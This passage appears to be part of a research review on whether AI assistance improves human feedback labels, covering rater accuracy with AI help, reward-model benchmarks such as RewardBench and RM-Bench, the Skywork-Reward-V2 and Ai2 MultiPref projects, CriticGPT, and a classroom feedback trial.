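| All questions | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Accuracy fell similarly with Gemini, from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong. These comparisons are only observational, and the assistants' suggestions could differ from the answers the models gave when working alone.

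With assistance, people's mistakes moved towards the questions that the model also got wrong. If this pattern is real, it matters more for training than average accuracy does, because labels that share the model's mistakes are less useful for correcting it. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose. A developer who cares more about catching unsafe plans than about avoiding false alarms might prefer unassisted raters, even though raters with Gemini's help were more accurate overall.

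Raters also had trouble recognising a correct answer among Sonnet's suggestions. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Among raters who chose a suggestion, only 11% picked the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about values. There were at most three suggestions, so picking one at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They seem to have been convinced by the same wrong answers that Sonnet ranked first.

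## Benchmarks and models trained on the labels

Writing new questions and establishing the right answers takes a lot of work, so testers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of requests, each with two or more answers and a record of which one is best.

A tester can measure judge accuracy by having assisted and unassisted raters label the benchmark's items and counting how often each group picks the answer the benchmark records as best. Alternatively, both groups can label ordinary training data. The tester then trains one reward model on each set of labels and scores both models on the benchmark. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the best answer the highest score.

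The two methods can give different results because training averages out random mistakes. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, but slips reverse 10% of the assisted labels and 20% of the unassisted ones. Assisted raters would then choose the better answer 82% of the time and unassisted raters 74%, so labelling the benchmark directly would show a benefit of eight percentage points. But with enough labels, both reward models would get the item right, giving the better answer a higher reward by about 1.5 with assisted labels and 1.0 with unassisted ones. Training would not average out a consistent mistake, which would show up in the benchmark results if the benchmark included items that test for it.

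### How benchmarks decide which answer is right

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored reward models on seven benchmarks. The oldest, RewardBench, has 2,985 items on chat, safety and reasoning. Its makers built the pairs of answers semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. Newer benchmarks are harder and define the right answer in different ways.

JudgeBench draws on existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, where the right answer is known. It measures correctness alone, but some of its categories are small. The published coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests there are only 42 coding pairs. One pair would then shift the coding score by 2.4 percentage points, so a small benefit from assistance could easily go unnoticed.

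RewardBench 2 uses new requests written by people, in categories such as factuality, maths, safety and precise instruction following. The reward model has to find the best of several answers, which is harder than choosing between two. A reward model that scores the right answer above a wrong one 93% of the time will rank it above three wrong ones only about 80% of the time, if the comparisons are independent. Some items also require a minimum gap between scores, which is useful because reinforcement learning responds to the size of the gap, while ordinary benchmark accuracy only counts which answer scored higher.

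Of these three benchmarks, only RM-Bench varies style systematically. The two answers in each pair differ very little in content, for example by a single word that makes one of them factually wrong. On normal items, the answers match in style. On hard items, the wrong answer has the better style. The styles also differ on easy items, where, judging by the scores, the right answer usually has the better style.

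| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The older Skywork model, in the second row, did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was better presented. If AI help leads raters to reward polish, a reward model trained on their labels should improve on easy items and get worse on hard ones. The average might hardly change, so a tester should report the three levels separately.

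### Sending some items to people and others to AI

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a project at the research institute Ai2 that compared sources of labels by training reward models on them. The researchers built MultiPref, a data set of over 10,000 comparisons with labels from both GPT-4 and people recruited on Prolific. They could then make many versions of the data set, taking some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4.

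They trained reward models on some of these mixes and scored them on RewardBench. They then fitted a regression that predicted the score from the kinds of items people had labelled, such as those with long requests or two similar answers. They used it to estimate the scores of many other mixes without training a reward model on each, and chose the mix with the highest predicted score.

Training on a mix with about 37% human labels gave better results on RewardBench than training on human labels alone, and the researchers found similar patterns in other data sets. Human labels were most useful for requests that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. Miranda suggests that simple requests may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for AI.

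Every mix covered the same comparisons, so extra data can't explain the result. But each label came either from a person or from GPT-4, and nobody labelled an item with AI help. The project therefore shows that AI can replace some human labels, but it doesn't show that AI help makes people's labels better. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose the mix and to measure it, so the benefit might be smaller on a benchmark they hadn't used to choose it.

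A tester could adapt the method by collecting both an assisted and an unassisted label for every item, then training reward models on different mixes of the two. Comparing those models would show the tester which kinds of items benefit from assistance, which a single comparison of the assisted and unassisted groups would not.

### Human labels with and without AI tools

The Skywork project comes closer to testing assistance, because its annotators used AI tools. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public data sets and kept 26 million for their main reward models. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them, and AI models handled the rest. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which would total roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels.

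The main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% across the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. This gap is only weak evidence about the effect of assistance, because the two models differed in their training data, how the researchers filtered it, and their base models. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons gave almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the earlier model.

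A smaller experiment is more informative. The same annotators labelled three sets of comparisons with different amounts of help:

- For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers.
- For another, they also saw AI-written notes on the task, which described what a good answer needed and how to judge it.
- For the remaining set, they had the notes and could also use search engines and leading chatbots, but the rules forbade them to leave the decision entirely to AI.

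The researchers added each set to the same starting data and trained a reward model.

| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People alone | 71.4 |
| People with AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| People with notes, search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Full help added 2.8 points compared with people working alone, and the notes by themselves added 0.7. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained reward models on all three sets and found that their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from full help is much larger than that difference, but the gain from the notes is barely larger.

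The experiment still doesn't isolate AI assistance. Search engines may account for much of the gain, since the protocol required annotators to use one for fact-checking. Annotators also had to discard a comparison if they couldn't decide which answer was better, so help could have changed which comparisons they kept as well as how they labelled them. Liu and colleagues don't say what order the annotators did the three sets in, so practice could have contributed too. They also report a single score for each condition and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

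In a cleaner version, both groups would label the same comparisons, and the reward models would train on the same set of them, so that only the labels differed. The tester would train each reward model several times to measure random variation. A third group with a search engine but no AI would help separate the effect of the AI from that of the search engine.

Other results from the project suggest that people contributed something AI labels lacked. In one round, filtering comparisons with AI alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, a process with human guidance had reached 79.0, while a similar process without it had reached 74.2. But the people involved had AI tools, so these results favour assisted people over AI alone and don't show how unassisted people would have done.

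### Biased answer keys and leaked items

A benchmark's answer key can contain the same mistakes as the labels under test. RMB, another of the seven benchmarks, is based on GPT-4 ratings that people then checked. PPE Preference uses votes from Chatbot Arena, so any preference the voters have for long or confident answers becomes part of the key. Assisted raters could do better on RMB by picking up GPT-4's rating tendencies from a related assistant, and better on PPE Preference by favoring the same traits as the voters.

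The Skywork researchers, for example, relabelled comparisons from their own "gold" data and measured how often each method matched the original labels.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Human curation with AI seems to beat people alone by six points on objective questions, but the combined methods had an advantage because the annotators who made the gold labels had also used AI tools. In the last row, the AI also received examples from the gold data.

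The size of this advantage depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose assisted raters, unassisted raters and the answer key are each right on 80% of items, and the key came from people who used the same assistant. If the unassisted raters' errors are independent of the key's, they match it on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of items. If the assisted raters repeat half of the key's errors, they and the key are both right on 70% of items and both wrong on 10%. They therefore match on 80%, so assistance appears to add 12 points of accuracy even though both groups are equally accurate.

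Benchmark items can also leak into training data. Liu and colleagues removed comparisons that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark request. They later searched both requests and answers for shared runs as short as five words, used an AI model to separate real leaks from common phrases, and found no further leaks. This is a careful check for copied text, but it could miss reworded items.

Cleaning the reward model's training data also doesn't remove any benchmark answers that the assistant has memorized. JudgeBench takes its questions from existing tests, and the assistant may have seen those questions and their answers during its own training. When raters label the benchmark directly, the assistant can then give correct answers from memory, even if it couldn't solve similar new questions. Training a reward model on other data reduces this problem, because the raters and their assistant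 don't see the benchmark while labelling. For direct labelling, the safest remedy is to write new questions after the developer has finished training the assistant.

### Does a better score mean a better trained model?

Developers have good reason to distrust a high score on one benchmark. According to Liu and colleagues, several studies found that RewardBench scores had a weak or negative correlation with how well reward models worked in practice. In their own comparison of 31 open reward models, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard was less varied than it seemed.

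RewardBench 2 is more closely related to the results of training, as are PPE and RMB, according to the same paper. The researchers also ran a direct test, using four reward models to train two small chat models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They measured the results on four tests of chat answers, which rely on AI judges. The table gives the average score on these tests. (It assumes that two slightly different spellings of the first reward model's name refer to the same model.)

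| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Trained Llama model | Trained Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | n/a | n/a | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

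For both chat models, the average of the seven benchmarks ranked the four reward models in the same order as the results of training. RewardBench alone ranked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model above the newer 4-billion-parameter one, but the newer one produced better chat models. This supports using several benchmarks, although a random ranking of four reward models would be correct one time in 24.

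The first reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, but training the Llama model with it made that model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. The same reward model improved the Qwen model by almost six points. Whether a set of labels helps can therefore depend on which model the developer trains, and developers can't learn this from the reward model's benchmark score.

The comparison also favoured the newer reward models because the researchers took the training requests from their own pool of comparisons, which had supplied the data for those models. The newer models may have been better partly because the requests resembled their training data. AI judges scored the final chat models, so some of the gains could have come from style.

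### Training the final model on each kind of feedback

Comparing a model trained on assisted feedback with one trained on unassisted feedback avoids having to guess how well the labels will work. Both models should start from the same point and learn from feedback on the same items, so that only the assistance differs. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive to run.

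To find out how many problems CriticGPT should point out to produce the best training data, the researchers would have needed a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. The four settings they tried and an unassisted group would require five rounds. If each round used 10,000 reviews at the contractors' typical 50 minutes per review, the reviews alone would take over 40,000 hours.

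Training results vary randomly, so a comparison needs repeated runs, which adds to the cost. Suppose repeated training on the same labels gives scores with a standard deviation of one point, and assistance raises the average score by one point. A developer would need about 16 training runs for each kind of feedback to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. With only one run of each, the model trained on unassisted feedback could easily score higher.

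The developer could start with a smaller version. The Skywork labels took between ten seconds and five minutes each and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Even at $0.70 each, 20,000 assisted and 20,000 unassisted labels would cost $28,000, and the developer could use them to train small open models many times. The result might not hold for larger models or for difficult code reviews, but the experiment would test whether assisted labels produce better models than unassisted ones.

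The CriticGPT project made a related comparison between critic models trained on different data. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who planted a bug in a program and then ranked critiques of the program, so they knew of at least one real problem. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on rankings of critiques of unmodified programs, where contractors had no known bug to check against. These critics did much worse in automated evaluations by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because contractors agreed with each other less when they had no known bug.

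This is some evidence that giving raters useful information can improve the model trained on their judgements. However, a bug description known to be correct helps much more than a critic that is sometimes wrong. The programs also differed, since many unmodified ones had no serious bugs. Leaving out most of the training data probably also left fewer rankings to learn from.

A training test can still give the wrong answer if the developer evaluates the final models badly. If contractors from the same pool as the original raters compare the models' outputs, any blind spots the two groups share will also affect that comparison. For code, the developer could avoid this by running the models' programs against hidden tests.

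The average result could also hide the consistent new biases that McAleese and colleagues warn about. For example, a model could learn to avoid a harmless coding pattern because the critic wrongly flags it. A developer could look for such patterns in the assistant's false alarms before training, then test both final models on requests where those patterns are useful.

### Teaching assistants with and without AI help

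Teachers also give feedback to improve someone's work, and researchers can measure whether the feedback does so. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested AI help for 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. Students wrote a draft, received comments and then revised the draft.

The AI system, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to check each essay against the course's marking criteria. For each criterion, it highlighted relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met it and suggested a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted a suggestion or wrote their own comment. Teaching assistants in the unassisted condition had the same criteria and a collection of comments from earlier terms, but no AI suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned teaching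 assistants and their classes to one condition for the first essay and switched them for the second, so each teaching assistant gave feedback both with and without the AI.

Students' scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points between drafts with AI help and 17 without it. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that AI help improved the final draft by 5 points, or roughly two more criteria met. They give the effect size as 0.50 standard deviations and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. But final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, or a move to about the 62nd percentile. They probably calculated the larger figure from the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments.

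The main weakness is that the AI system used to suggest comments also scored the drafts. If it applied a criterion wrongly, its suggestions could lead students to write to that wrong version, and it would then give them higher scores for doing so. An expert checked 60 essays against 35 criteria each, and the system's judgements matched 84.6% of the expert's. That makes it a reasonable scorer overall, but the check doesn't show whether its errors favoured the assisted group. Errors that raised that group's scores by 5 points more than the other group's would account for the whole effect.

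Teaching assistants also wrote more when they had help, averaging 286 words of feedback per essay compared with 157 without it, in about the same time. As with CriticGPT, some of the benefit might come simply from making more comments.

An optional test that students took after revising was a more independent measure. People graded the test without knowing which feedback each student had received. The average scores were 59% for students who received AI-assisted feedback and 56% for those who received unassisted feedback, but after statistical adjustment the difference was −0.7 points and not significant.

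That adjustment included the quality of the final draft, so it removed any learning that came from writing a better one. In the same analysis, a 5-point improvement in the draft was associated with less than half a point on the test, so adding that learning back leaves an estimated effect close to zero. Participation was also 6 to 7 points lower in the assisted group for each essay, a difference the researchers report as not significant.

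*AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* (France, 2026), the university's own account, says that AI can "improve learning outcomes". The better drafts support that claim only if a better draft counts as learning, because the separate test showed no clear benefit. Lu and colleagues note that each revision gave students only one chance to practise an idea, so any effect on learning was probably too small for the trial to detect.
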